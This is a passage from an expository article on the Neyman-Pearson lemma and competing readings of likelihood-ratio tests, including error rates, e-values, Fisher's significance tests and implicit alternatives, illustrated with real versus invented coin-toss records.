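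Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, tested this on methods that physicists use to search for new particles. The ordinary data were pairs of standard normal values, and the anomalies were pairs of normal values with mean 1 instead of 0. Two of the detectors learned only what ordinary data look like. A third was a classifier trained to tell a purely ordinary set from a set containing 10% anomalies. Its output estimates the likelihood ratio of the mixed set to the ordinary set, which is 0.9 + 0.1 × Q(x)/P(x) and so ranks samples in the same order as Q(x)/P(x).

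All three detectors worked in the original coordinates. The team then changed the coordinates so that the ordinary data were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two detectors without an alternative hypothesis failed. Under another change of coordinates, those two systematically discarded the anomalies. The third detector, a classifier, performed equally well in all three sets of coordinates. The team notes that a sensible choice of coordinates can still help in practice by making a network easier to train.

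### The best possible error rates

A test's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots its power against its false positive rate as the threshold varies. The rows of the table of cutoffs are points on such a curve. By the lemma, no score has a higher curve than the likelihood ratio at any false positive rate. *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences* (Mullhaupt and Peng, 2025) describes the lemma's error rates as the best possible ROC curve turned upside down.

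The likelihood ratio's ROC curve is highest everywhere, so it also has the greatest area under it. This area is the probability that the score ranks a random sample from Q above a random sample from P, counting a tie as half. The area is 0.90 for the switch-counting test. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (Chen and Lei, 2026) measures how far apart two distributions are by how much the likelihood ratio's area exceeds 0.5, the value for guessing.

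The area covers all thresholds at once. Often we want to know how often the best test gives the right answer when half the samples come from each distribution. A test is right about P's samples with probability 1 − size and about Q's samples with probability equal to its power, so its accuracy is

½(1 − size) + ½ × power = ½ + ½(power − size).

Power can exceed size by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of samples. A test reaches this maximum by rejecting exactly the samples for which Q(x) is greater than P(x). The best accuracy is therefore (1 + total variation distance)/2.

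For the coin and the inventor, this set is the records with 12 or more switches. The distance is 0.818 − 0.180 = 0.638, and the best accuracy is 82%. Someone who saw only the number of heads could do no better than 60% accuracy.

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) applies the formula to experiments in which people try to tell real images from an algorithm's output. The formula gives the success rate of an ideal observer, which no human observer can exceed. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an essay on detecting AI-written text, likewise concludes that if the distributions of human and AI text overlap, even the best possible detector will make some errors. More training data can bring a detector closer to the minimum error rate but cannot lower that minimum.

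### What more data adds

Log ratios add over independent samples, as they did for the two records of HTH. They also add over the neighbouring pairs within one record, because each switch or repeat is independent of the others, whether the record comes from the coin or the inventor. Each switch adds 0.485 bits to the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, and each repeat subtracts 0.737 bits. Fifteen switches and four repeats give 4.33 bits, so the ratio is 2^4.33, or about 20.

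On average, a pair from the coin lowers the total by 0.126 bits, and a pair from the inventor raises it by 0.119 bits. The gap between the two average totals grows in proportion to the number of pairs, but the random spread around each grows only with the square root of that number, so the two sources are easier to tell apart in a longer record. The next table gives the best cutoff that keeps the size at or below 1%.

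| Tosses | Reject at | Size | Inventions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 or more switches | 0.96% | 72% |
| 101 | 63 or more | 0.60% | 5.3% |
| 201 | 117 or more | 0.97% | 0.02% |

Stein's lemma, also called the Chernoff–Stein lemma, gives the long-run rate of this improvement. At a fixed size, the share of inventions missed eventually shrinks like 2^(−nD), where n is the number of independent observations and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q, the average of log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) over samples from P. Here D is the 0.126 bits by which each pair from the coin lowers the total, so the miss rate eventually halves with about every eight extra tosses.

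The miss rate has not reached that pace by 200 tosses. If it halved every eight tosses, it would halve 12 or 13 times between the last two rows of the table. It halves only about eight times, because the cutoff has to stay about 2.3 standard deviations above the coin's average to keep the size near 1%. At 200 tosses, that margin is still a large part of the gap between the coin and the inventor, and its share of the gap shrinks slowly.

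Errors fall more slowly if we want both kinds to disappear. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, derives the rate at which the average of the two errors falls, called the Chernoff distance. In our example it is 0.031 bits per pair, so the average error eventually halves about every 33 tosses. The cutoff has to move from near the coin's average of 50% switches to near 60%, between the averages of the coin and the inventor.

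These rates depend on independence, which is harder to justify for text. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out that a document's word count is not its number of independent samples. We can still calculate a document's log ratio by adding the contribution of each word given the words before it. But the total may not grow steadily, and *Who Wrote This?* notes that a detector's error approaches zero with longer texts only under further assumptions about how human and machine texts differ.

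### One test for many alternatives

We assumed that the inventor switches 70% of the time. We rarely know this rate, but for this family of inventors the best test is the same for any rate r above 0.5. The ratio is (2r)ˢ × (2 − 2r)¹⁹⁻ˢ, which rises with s for every such r, so the best test rejects the records with the most switches. The cutoff depends only on the size we allow under P. Rejecting at 15 or more switches is therefore the most powerful test of its size against every inventor in this family who switches more often than a coin.

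The test's power still depends heavily on r. It catches 7% of the sequences invented by someone who switches 60% of the time, 28% at a rate of 70%, and 96% at 90%. So we can choose the best test without knowing r, but we cannot tell how often it will miss an invented sequence.

Such a family has a monotone likelihood ratio, meaning that the ratio rises with the same summary of the data, here the number of switches, for every alternative in the family. Neyman and Pearson found several such families. They also noted that when one test is best against every alternative, knowing exactly how likely each alternative is could not improve the test.

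One of Neyman and Pearson's examples shows that the best summary of the data may not be the usual one. Suppose five measurements come from a normal distribution with a known mean, and we want to test whether its standard deviation is larger than claimed. The best test uses the average squared distance from the known mean, rather than the sample variance, which uses distances from the sample's own average. If the true standard deviation is twice the claimed one, the best test of size 1% fails to detect the difference 42% of the time, while a test of the same size based on the sample variance fails 49% of the time.

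The property fails if the family also includes people who switch too rarely. The best test against them rejects records with few switches, so no single test is best against everyone, and the choice of alternative then affects the verdict.

### What the lemma assumes

The guarantee holds only if we fix P, Q and the threshold before seeing the sample. Suppose a teacher tests for too many switches after noticing that a record has a lot of them, but would have tested for too few if it had only a few. The first test rejects records with 15 or more switches, and the second rejects records with four or fewer. Each test has a size of 0.96%, but the teacher's procedure rejects genuine records 1.9% of the time.

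The lemma also assumes that P and Q are exactly right, and small errors in them can make the test unreliable. If a model wrongly gives a genuine symbol a probability near zero under P, one appearance of that symbol can outweigh thousands of other observations. One remedy is to assume only that the true distributions lie within some total variation distance of P and Q, and to look for the test with the best worst-case performance. Peter Huber solved this problem in the 1960s, and *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) rederives his solution by a different method. The best test still uses a likelihood ratio, but it clips each observation's ratio at an upper and a lower limit, which limits how much any single observation can affect the outcome.

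The lemma identifies the best test only for telling P from Q, which may not be what a user wants. Operators of a neural network, for example, usually want to know when its answers are unreliable. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the likelihood ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs is the best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs but does not account for the network's errors. A network may handle an unfamiliar input well and get a familiar one wrong, so a different score is best for predicting its mistakes.

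## What does an optimal test say about one particular sample?

A teacher who has rejected the record that starts HTHH wants to know whether the student made it up. The lemma doesn't answer that question, because it is about how the test performs over many records. The test rejects 0.96% of the coin's records and 28% of the inventor's, and these rates are the same whether or not this record is genuine. Realism scores have the same problem, because people usually read them as verdicts on a single image or text.

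Neyman and Pearson raised this problem at the start of their 1933 paper, using a question the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had considered: how to tell whether stars that appear close together in the sky form a real group. We could calculate how rarely stars would appear so close by chance, but Bertrand doubted that any such test was reliable. Émile Borel thought it could work if the investigator chose the right feature to calculate.

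Neyman and Pearson agreed with Bertrand about any particular group of stars. They wrote that a test cannot by itself provide valuable evidence that a hypothesis is true or false, unless the observation settles the matter with certainty. They agreed with Borel that we can find good "rules to govern our behaviour", which rarely reject true hypotheses and reject false ones often enough. But such a rule does not show whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case.

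### Neyman's rules for acting

Neyman held to this view for decades. Neyman (1957), in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, divides the last stage of research into three steps. Scientists imagine several hypotheses, deduce what each would lead them to observe, and then decide what to do. The second step is reasoning, but the third is an "act of will". One of his examples is a mouse-breeding experiment analysed by the statistician Ronald Fisher. Chance would have produced a result as extreme as Fisher's less than 1% of the time, so Fisher concluded that the result was not due to chance. Neyman objects that this doesn't follow, since chance does sometimes produce such results, and that Fisher was taking a calculated risk.

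Neyman also thought it useless to regulate scientists' beliefs with a formula, because people's actions depend on the possible consequences as well as on their beliefs. He was convinced that his flights would end safely, but he still bought insurance. On this view, a teacher who rejects a record takes the action the rule prescribes, such as asking the student to toss the coin again, but need not believe that the student cheated.

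This reading goes no further than what the lemma proves, and it suits anyone who screens many samples and cares about overall error rates. It suits a single record less well. Mayo (1992), in *Did Pearson Reject the Neyman-Pearson Philosophy of Statistics?*, points out that such a test gives the same report for a result just past the cutoff as for one far beyond it. The teacher's test rejects records with 15 switches and records with 19, although their likelihood ratios are 20 and 598.

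Another complaint is that scientists want to find out what is true, not just decide how to act. The philosopher Henry Kyburg mocked the idea that accepting a hypothesis might only mean that "Mr. Doe" should offer no more than $36.52 for a bag of bolts. Neyman's own language was sometimes less strict. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) quotes a 1976 remark in which he said he preferred "no evidence against H is found" to "do not reject H".

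### Pearson's evidential reading

Egon Pearson came to think that tests could also help to interpret a single result. In 1947 he distinguished routine, repeated decisions from isolated investigations. His example of an isolated one was a trial of two kinds of naval shell, in which two of 12 shells of one kind and five of eight of the other failed to pierce an armour plate.

Pearson calculated how often a difference at least that large would arise if the two kinds of shell were equally good. One method gave 5.2% and another 2.5%. Under an automatic 5% rule, the choice of method would decide the outcome, but Pearson wrote that no responsible statistician would follow such a rule here. Both figures cast considerable doubt on the two kinds being equally good.

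Nobody was going to repeat the trial, so it is unclear why long-run frequencies should matter. Pearson suggested that imagining repetitions might give the "clarity of view needed for sound judgment", but he did not insist on this. In a 1974 note to the statistician Allan Birnbaum, he regretted that people had focused so much on the behavioural interpretation.

In Pearson's account, we first order the possible results by how strongly they incline us to reject P in favour of the alternatives. We then calculate how often P would produce a result that ranks at least as high as the one we observed. For the coin, we rank records by their number of switches. The coin produces 15 or more switches 0.96% of the time and 19 switches once in 524,288 records, so this account treats the two records very differently.

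Mayo compares the two steps to marking an exam and then asking what the mark means. A score of 65% is a poor sign of knowledge if students who know only a fifth of the material often do that well. Similarly, a likelihood ratio of 20 would mean little if the coin often produced ratios that high.

The same reasoning applies to records that pass the test. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) argues that error rates matter for inference because they show which hypotheses have passed a severe test. A hypothesis has passed a severe test if it would probably have failed that test had it been false. Suppose a record has 11 switches, so the teacher accepts it. Someone who switches 70% of the time would produce more than 11 switches in 82% of records, so the record is fairly good evidence against that kind of inventor. Someone who switches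 60% of the time would do so in only 49% of records, so the record is little evidence against that kind.

### Birnbaum's grades of evidence

*The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory* (Birnbaum, 1977) explicitly distinguishes two ways to read a test result. On the behavioural reading we "decide to" do something, such as withhold a batch of lamps from sale, while on the evidential reading we "decide that" the data strongly support a hypothesis. Birnbaum thought that scientists mostly use tests in the second way. He held that, under any plausible concept of evidence, strong evidence for Q should be rare when P is true and much more common when Q is true.

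Birnbaum graded some examples by their error rates. The last column of this table, calculated from those rates, shows how many times more often the test reaches the verdict when the favoured hypothesis is true than when the other is.

| False positive rate | Miss rate | Verdict | Birnbaum's grade | Relative frequency of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | Reject P | Conclusive | Infinite |
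| 1% | 20% | Reject P | Very strong | 80 |
| 6% | 8% | Reject P | Strong | 15 |
| 0% | 20% | Accept P | Weak | 5 |
| 50% | 50% | Reject P | Worthless | 1 |

The grades follow the last column exactly. The teacher's test rejects the inventor's records 29 times as often as the coin's, so a rejection gives between strong and very strong evidence that a record was invented. An acceptance gives almost no evidence that a record is real, because the test accepts 99% of the coin's records and 72% of the inventor's.

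Mayo objects to this scheme because two results can have the same error rates and still differ greatly as evidence. Birnbaum grades the verdict, so records with 15 and 19 switches get the same grade. If we calculate the relative frequency for the record instead of the verdict, we get the likelihood ratio.

### The law of likelihood

In 1965 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed the law of likelihood, under which data favour Q over P if they are more probable under Q, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018), a chapter by Mayo, sets out the law and the case against it.

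The law's best-known defender, the statistician Richard Royall, separated three questions we might ask after an observation:

- What should we believe?
- What should we do?
- How should we interpret the observation as evidence for one hypothesis over another?

Royall uses Bayesian probability to decide what to believe, error rates (sometimes along with how bad each error would be) to decide what to do, and the likelihood ratio to measure the evidence in the sample. On this view, Neyman was right about how to act but did not explain how to measure evidence.

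By the law of likelihood, a record with 15 switches favours the inventor over the coin by a factor of 20, and one with 19 switches by a factor of 598. We don't need to know what other records the coin might have produced. Supporters of the law count this as an advantage. Harold Jeffreys, a Bayesian, questioned why an inference from an experiment should depend on results that could have happened but didn't.

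However, the law applies only to hypotheses that assign a definite probability to the data. "The student switches more often than a coin does" covers every rate above 50%, so it assigns no definite probability. A record with 15 switches favours a 70% switcher over the coin, but favours the coin over a 99% switcher by a factor of about 220. Royall accepts that the law can't be used to assess the broader claim, and thinks this is correct.

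Hacking abandoned the law of likelihood within a few years, partly because of an example in which an army captures an enemy tank with the serial number 2176, and the numbers start at 1. The best-supported hypothesis is that the enemy made exactly 2,176 tanks. The likelihood ratio of that hypothesis to one of 3,000 tanks is 3,000/2,176, or about 1.4. Two hypotheses about the width of a grating, measured with ordinary random error, could have the same ratio. Hacking was not inclined to say that the support was the same in both cases.

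### A rival chosen to fit

In a harder case that Royall discusses, someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck and turns over the ace of diamonds. A trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds would always give that card, while a normal deck gives it with probability 1/52, so the likelihood ratio is 52 in favour of the trick deck. Any other card would have favoured its own trick deck just as strongly. Anyone who compares the normal deck with whichever trick deck matches the card drawn will therefore always report strong evidence against the normal deck, even when the deck is normal.

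We could do the same with coin tosses by supposing that the student set out to write exactly this record. Its probability is then 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1,048,576 for every possible record. Mayo objects that the law lets us look for such a rival after seeing the data, and that the ratio does not reflect how easy it was to find one. If P is true, the chance of finding a better-fitting rival in these cases is 100%, so finding one is not evidence against P. Birnbaum, who had at first supported the likelihood approach, concluded in 1969 that it could not control the probability of misleading interpretations.

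Royall replies that this confuses evidence with belief. The ace does favour the trick deck by 52 to 1, but we had good reason to doubt that anyone would make a deck of 52 aces of diamonds. Even if we suspected a trick, the trickster could have chosen any of 52 cards, and the 1 in 52 chance of choosing this one cancels the factor of 52 from the evidence.

The reply supports the law as an account of how evidence compares two given hypotheses, but it doesn't justify reporting the ratio alone, because readers cannot tell from the number whether the alternative was chosen before the data were seen. A realism score avoids the objection if its alternative is chosen in advance.

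### From the ratio to a probability

Bayes' theorem shows how to combine the ratio with what we knew beforehand. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of the other one, and

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds before we see the record, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. If students invent one record in ten, the prior odds of invention are 1 to 9. The record that starts HTHH multiplies them by 20.2, so the posterior odds are 2.24 to 1, or a probability of 69%. If students invent one record in a hundred, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and the same record raises the probability of invention from 1% to only 17%.

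We can check this by counting records in a batch of 10,000. The inventor's records have exactly 15 switches 14.9% of the time, and the coin's records do 0.74% of the time.

| Records with exactly 15 switches | One in ten invented | One in a hundred invented |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | 149 | 15 |
| Genuine | 67 | 73 |
| Share invented | 69% | 17% |

The probability that the student is innocent is 31% in the first batch and 83% in the second, so it is different from the test's false positive rate of 0.96%. If a false accusation is again twice as bad as a miss, the record justifies an accusation only in the first batch.

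The verdict "reject" is less informative than the record itself. If the teacher knows only that the test rejected a record from the first batch, the probability that it was invented is 76%, because the rejected records include some with more than 15 switches.

The Bayesian step gives the teacher a direct answer, but it needs a base rate. Pearson objected that when he had only vague prior ideas, he might give widely different probabilities for the same hypotheses at different times. For coin tosses, we could estimate the base rate from earlier classes. It is harder to estimate how often photographs on a new website are fake, and that rate may change from month to month. The likelihood ratio does not depend on the base rate, so one person can report it and each reader can apply their own prior.

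### The ratio as a bet

An e-value is a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 over samples from P. Statisticians have long used such scores but began to study them as a subject in their own right only around 2020. The likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x) is an e-value for any Q we fix in advance. When we average it over samples from P, we weight each sample by P(x), which cancels the denominator, so the average is the sum of Q(x) over all samples, which is 1. In the three-toss example, the ratios 1.44, 0.96 and 0.64 occur with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 under the coin, and their average is 0.36 + 0.48 + 0.16 = 1.

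The trick-deck ratio fails this condition. It is 52 for every card, so it averages 52 under a normal deck.

A score that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach k at most 1/k of the time, since otherwise those samples alone would push the average above 1. The coin therefore produces a ratio of 20 or more at most 5% of the time. This bound holds for any Q without further calculation. The exact figure here is 0.96%, about five times smaller, for two reasons. The bound allows the high ratios to contribute the whole average of 1, but here they contribute only 0.28. It also treats each of them as exactly 20, but they average 29. Dividing 0.28 by 29 gives the exact figure.

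Relying on the bound reduces the test's power. To guarantee a false positive rate of 1% with the bound, the teacher has to require a likelihood ratio of 100, which takes 17 switches. That rule catches 4.6% of the inventor's records, while the most powerful test catches 28% at nearly the same nominal rate.

Chugg and colleagues explain e-values as the winnings of a gambler who bets against P at fair odds. Suppose the gambler starts with $1 and, before each toss after the first, bets 70% of the money on a switch and 30% on a repeat. At even odds, a switch multiplies the money by 1.4 and a repeat multiplies it by 0.6. After 15 switches and four repeats, the gambler has $20.16, which equals the likelihood ratio. If the coin is fair, no betting strategy makes money on average, so large winnings are evidence against the coin being fair.

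*Continuous Testing* (Koning, 2025) shows that the Neyman-Pearson test is also a bet. It stakes the whole dollar on the record having 15 or more switches, and pays $104 if it does and nothing otherwise. This bet gives the best chance of reaching $104 if the inventor wrote the record. Used as a bet, the likelihood ratio instead maximises the average logarithm of the winnings, so it pays something for 14 switches and more for 19 than for 15.

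### Deciding after seeing the data

A fixed-size test requires us to choose the false positive rate in advance. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2025) describes an epidemiologist who waits for the result and then rejects at whatever level it just reaches. If she would do this at any level up to 10%, her real false positive rate is 10%, even when she reports 1%. Because the level is fixed in advance, a result far beyond the threshold gives no stronger guarantee than one that barely passes. For example, a company that tested a drug at the 5% level can only guarantee an investor a 5% false positive rate, even if the result was much stronger.

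E-values let us choose the level after seeing the sample, but they give a different guarantee. Suppose the teacher receives a penalty of 1/α for each genuine record rejected at a claimed level of α, so a false rejection at 5% adds 20 and one at 1% adds 100. If the teacher fixes the level in advance and the test has exactly that size, the average penalty over genuine records is 1. If the teacher rejects any record with 13 or more switches and claims the lowest level that each record reaches, the average is 5.8. If the teacher claims a level of 1 divided by the likelihood ratio, the penalty equals the ratio, so the average is at most 1.

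This guarantee limits the average cost of false rejections. It does not ensure that claims made at the 1% level are false at most 1% of the time when P is true. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes that as the strongest guarantee one could hope for. E-values only ensure that the error rate at the chosen level, divided by that level, averages at most 1. Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, proves that e-values keep control of this kind even if we decide what is at stake only after seeing the data, which p-values do not. (A p-value is the probability under P of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, such as Pearson's 5.2%.)

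E-values also let us decide when to stop collecting data. If the teacher keeps asking for more tosses and applies a 5% test after each one, even a fair coin will eventually fail. But with a fair coin, the chance that the running likelihood ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Researchers can also multiply the e-values from successive independent studies, even if they ran the second only because the first looked promising.

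A large e-value is evidence against P, but not necessarily for Q. For example, the file compressor zip can shorten the output of some standard random number generators, and the number of bits it saves is the base-2 logarithm of an e-value against a fair coin. Those savings are good evidence that the bits are not random. But Q here is the distribution implied by zip's code lengths, and nobody believes that it generated the bits.

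### Scoring one sample

The readings differ most clearly on a record picked because it looked suspicious. Suppose the teacher searches 500 records and pulls out one with 15 switches. If all 500 are genuine, the chance that at least one has 15 or more switches is about 99%. Someone who cares about error rates must therefore account for the search, and the teacher should require at least 18 switches to keep the chance of any false accusation below 5%. By the law of likelihood, the ratio for this record is still 20. A Bayesian with a known base rate also gets the same 69% or 17% as before, because the search does not change how often students invent records.

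Neyman's reading justifies using the ratio to decide which samples a rule should reject, but not as a score for one sample. The law of likelihood justifies the score as a comparison between P and a Q chosen beforehand. The e-value reading justifies it as evidence against P, even when Q is only a tool for testing P. Pearson's and Mayo's readings justify it if we also report how often P would produce a score at least that high, accounting for any search we did. To turn the score into a probability that the sample is unrealistic, we need Bayes' theorem and a base rate.

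## Can a sample be judged with no alternative in mind?

People often judge a sample without an alternative explanation in mind. They notice that a pattern would rarely arise by chance and conclude that chance did not produce it. In 1767 the English clergyman John Michell argued this way about the Pleiades, a tight cluster of bright stars. He put the odds at about 500,000 to 1 against six of 1,500 randomly scattered stars lying so close together.

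The 1933 paper opens with Bertrand's doubts about such arguments. He asked how anyone could define the peculiarity that chance supposedly cannot produce. Neyman and Pearson add that any exact angle between two stars has probability zero, so whatever angle we observe is as improbable as an event can be.

Rounding the angle doesn't solve the problem. If two stars lie at random points on the sky, the chance that they appear within 1 degree of each other is about 1 in 13,000. The chance that their separation is within 0.0044 degrees of a right angle is the same, yet nobody would take a right angle as a sign that two stars belong together.

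Borel replied that the argument works if the feature is "en quelque sorte remarquable" (in some way remarkable). This is sensible, but he doesn't say what makes a feature remarkable. Neyman and Pearson remark that statisticians seemed to have chosen their features by "happy intuition", and they wanted a general method instead. Their method starts from the alternative. Closeness is remarkable because gravity holds some stars together, and such a group would look close from Earth far more often than a random scatter would, whereas no known process sets stars at right angles.

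### Gosset's letter

The idea of bringing in the alternative came from William Gosset, a statistician at the Guinness brewery who published as "Student". In 1926 Egon Pearson wrote to Gosset, looking for a principle behind the tests that Gosset and Ronald Fisher had devised. Gosset suggested in his reply that a sample that is very improbable under a hypothesis inclines us to reject the hypothesis if some alternative would explain the sample "with a more reasonable probability" (quoted in Lehmann, 1994, *Jerzy Neyman*). Bartlett's *Neyman and the Theory of Statistical Inference* dates the reply to 11 May 1926.

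Pearson turned the suggestion into a formula by dividing the highest probability that any alternative gave the sample by its probability under the hypothesis. Neyman found this somewhat arbitrary. In February 1930 he wrote to Pearson that he had found "a rigorous argument in favour of the likelihood method". The argument was to maximise power at a fixed size, and a month later he had the lemma.

When Fisher attacked the Neyman-Pearson theory in 1955, Pearson answered that the "original heresy" had been his own. Mayo explains in *Egon Pearson's Heresy* that he meant the explicit use of alternatives, even if they specified only a direction. Her 1992 paper on Pearson gives the reason for using them, which is that one hypothesis alone allows too many different tests and provides no principled way to choose between them.

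### Fisher's case for a single hypothesis

Fisher thought that a significance test needed only the null hypothesis. His best-known example, in *The Design of Experiments* (1935), is a woman who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. She receives eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and must pick the four with the milk in first. If she cannot taste the difference, all 70 possible choices are equally likely, so she has a 1 in 70 chance (1.4%) of getting every cup right.

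In Fisher's tea-tasting experiment, the hypothesis that the woman is guessing gives every result a definite probability, but the hypothesis that she can taste the difference doesn't specify how often she is right. We would have to make up a success rate to calculate the test's power. Fisher saw no need to, since a perfect score is evidence against guessing whatever her true success rate is.

Fisher set out the logic in 1956, in *Statistical Methods and Scientific Inference*, when he discussed Michell's argument about the Pleiades. Either an exceptionally rare chance has occurred, or the theory that the stars are scattered at random is false. We can accept this without knowing how the cluster formed.

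Fisher also rejected the idea that a test can lead us to accept a hypothesis. *Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher on Statistical Tests* (Inman, 1994) reprints a 1935 exchange of letters in *Nature* that began with a complaint from Hugo Buchanan-Wollaston, a naturalist at a British fisheries laboratory. He wrote that passing a test for a bell curve doesn't show that a sample came from one, because infinitely many other curves would also pass. Fisher agreed, replying that tests can reject a hypothesis but can never establish that it is certainly true, so only people who misunderstand tests commit errors of the second kind.

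The 1919 eclipse expeditions, which tested whether the sun bends starlight as much as Einstein predicted, show why a failure to reject can mean little. *Statistical Tests and Scientific Inference* (2018) argues that photographs showing no bending would not have counted against Einstein, because the instruments were crude enough to miss such a small effect even if it was real.

Fisher did not rely on long-run error rates either. He held that the population of repeated samples exists only in the statistician's imagination. For him, the significance level measured how much reason we have to disbelieve the null hypothesis.

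Karl Pearson, Egon's father and the inventor of the chi-squared test of fit, objected in the same exchange that declaring a hypothesis false means declaring its opposite true, so Fisher could not reject hypotheses and also refuse ever to accept one. But the opposite of "the sample came from a bell curve" is only "it came from something else", which is vague enough for Fisher to accept easily.

Fisher was right that a rare enough result can discredit a hypothesis before anyone has a better one. The weak point is choosing which rare results to count. In the tea experiment, a woman who is guessing is exactly as likely to get every cup wrong as to get every cup right. Fisher counted the right answers because a woman who could taste the difference would give them. If we suspected instead that she could taste the difference but had the two names confused, we would count the wrong answers.

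Fisher came close to asking about power. Inman quotes his 1929 advice that scientists should claim to have demonstrated a phenomenon only once they know how to design experiments that "rarely fail to give a significant result". To know whether an experiment would rarely fail, they need some idea of how large the effect is.

Karl Pearson's own example in the exchange shows how far a result can depend on unstated choices. The astronomer James Jeans had compared the orbits of 116 pairs of stars with a theory of how elongated such orbits should be. He relied on the less elongated orbits and called the agreement "far too good to be accidental". Pearson calculated how often the theory would produce a worse fit:

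| Orbits included | Chance of a worse fit |
|---|---|
| The 83 least elongated | 0.79 |
| The next group, 89 in all | About 0.001 |
| The group after that, 102 in all | 0.00001 |
| All 116 | below 0.0000005 |

Jeans left out the most elongated orbits because astronomers find them harder to detect and measure. If that difficulty explains the shortage of these orbits in the sample, the theory may still be correct. The probability of the sample under the theory, however small, cannot show whether the theory is wrong or the observations missed these orbits.

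### Failures nobody foresaw

A good argument for keeping tests with no stated alternative is that a likelihood ratio compares only the accounts it is given, and both may be wrong. Suppose the teacher compares the fair coin with the inventor who switches 70% of the time, and a student hands in 20 heads in a row. The record has no switches, so the likelihood ratio of the inventor to the fair coin is 0.6¹⁹, which favours the fair coin by about 16,000 to 1. A Bayesian who considered only these two accounts would be almost certain that the record came from a fair coin. Yet a fair coin gives 20 identical faces in only one of every 524,288 records on average, and anyone who saw this record would check whether the coin had two heads.

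The ratio is correct, since the fair coin is a much better explanation than this inventor. But it only compares the two explanations, so it can't show that both are wrong.

George Box's *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) separates estimation, which takes a model for granted, from criticism, which asks whether the data cast doubt on the model. *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, 2013) argues that Bayes' theorem only redistributes probability among the models being considered, so it cannot show that the right model is missing.

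Some statisticians recommend predictive checks, whose main attraction is that we don't need to write down an alternative model first. We fit a model, use it to simulate many data sets, and compare these with the real data on some feature that matters, such as the longest run. If the real value lies far outside the simulated range, the model has failed in that respect, and the way it failed may suggest a better one.

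The eclipse astronomers used a similar check. They worried that a fault in the equipment might have shifted the stars on the photographs, so they photographed a different field of stars at the same altitude. Such a fault would have shifted those stars too, but the measurements showed no appreciable shift. This check covered many possible faults at once, without anyone having to work out in detail what each would do.

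Both kinds of check still depend on which feature someone chooses to examine. A check on the longest run would catch the 20 heads but would usually miss a record copied from another student.

### The alternative inside the test

For any test of P, we can construct an alternative against which that test is the most powerful. For example, the earlier rule rejects 20 tosses with four or fewer heads or 16 or more, and has a size of 1.2%. Suppose a student hands in an ordinary record half of the time, and otherwise keeps starting again until the record has a count that the rule rejects. This student hands in each rejected record 42.8 times as often as the coin produces it, and each other record half as often. A likelihood ratio test against this student therefore rejects exactly the same records as the rule, and by the lemma no test of that size has more power against this student.

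The construction works for any rule, so it doesn't show what the tester believes, and Fisher need not have accepted this student as a serious possibility. But it does show which fakes the rule is good at catching.

A test that rejects samples with low density implicitly assumes a flat alternative. Christopher Bishop pointed this out in 1994 in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, a paper on spotting inputs unlike a network's training data. Suppose Q has the same density k everywhere in some large region. The likelihood ratio there is k/P(x), so rejecting samples whose ratio is above c is the same as rejecting samples whose density under P is below k/c. A threshold on density is therefore the most powerful test against a flat alternative.

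This explains some of the odd results with coins. The flat alternative gives every record of tosses the same probability, so it is the fair coin. When P is also the fair coin, the test compares P with itself, so the ratio is always 1 and the test can't distinguish between records. When P is a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, the test compares it with a fair coin. Among records of twenty tosses, twenty heads is then the strongest evidence for P.

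For continuous quantities, whether a distribution is flat depends on the coordinates. In the exponential example, P has density e⁻ˣ, and we could record x itself, y = e⁻ˣ or z = e⁻²ˣ. A distribution that is flat in one of these is generally not flat in the others. The table converts each flat alternative to a distribution of x.

| Quantity whose density we threshold | The flat alternative, as a distribution of x | Values of x rejected |
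|---|---|---|
| x | Spread evenly from 0 up to some limit | The largest |
| y = e⁻ˣ | Exponential with rate 1, the same as P | None in particular, since the ratio is always 1 |
| z = e⁻²ˣ | Exponential with rate 2 | The smallest |

Thresholding the density of z therefore tests P against the exponential distribution with rate 2, whether or not there was any reason to suspect that alternative. This happens because changing coordinates changes which distribution is flat, even though it leaves the likelihood ratio between any two given distributions the same.

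Low density under P is also the wrong criterion for rejection when the rival is more concentrated than P. Neyman and Pearson show this in their 1933 paper with an example about the spread of five measurements. The measurements have a known mean of 0 and, under P, a standard deviation of σ. If we treat them as the coordinates of a point in five dimensions, P's density is highest at the centre and falls as we move outward. If the rival has a larger standard deviation, the best test rejects points outside a sphere. If it has a smaller one, the best test rejects points inside a sphere, which have the highest density under P. The earlier narrow-normal example is the same case with one measurement.

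For a size of 1%, the outer sphere has a radius of 3.88σ and the inner one 0.74σ. The table gives the power of each test.

| Standard deviation of the rival | Reject outside the outer sphere | Reject inside the inner sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 58% | 0.04% |
| σ/2 | About 1 in 100 billion | 18% |

Each test is the best of its size against one rival and worse than rejecting at random against the other.

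### Mendel's peas

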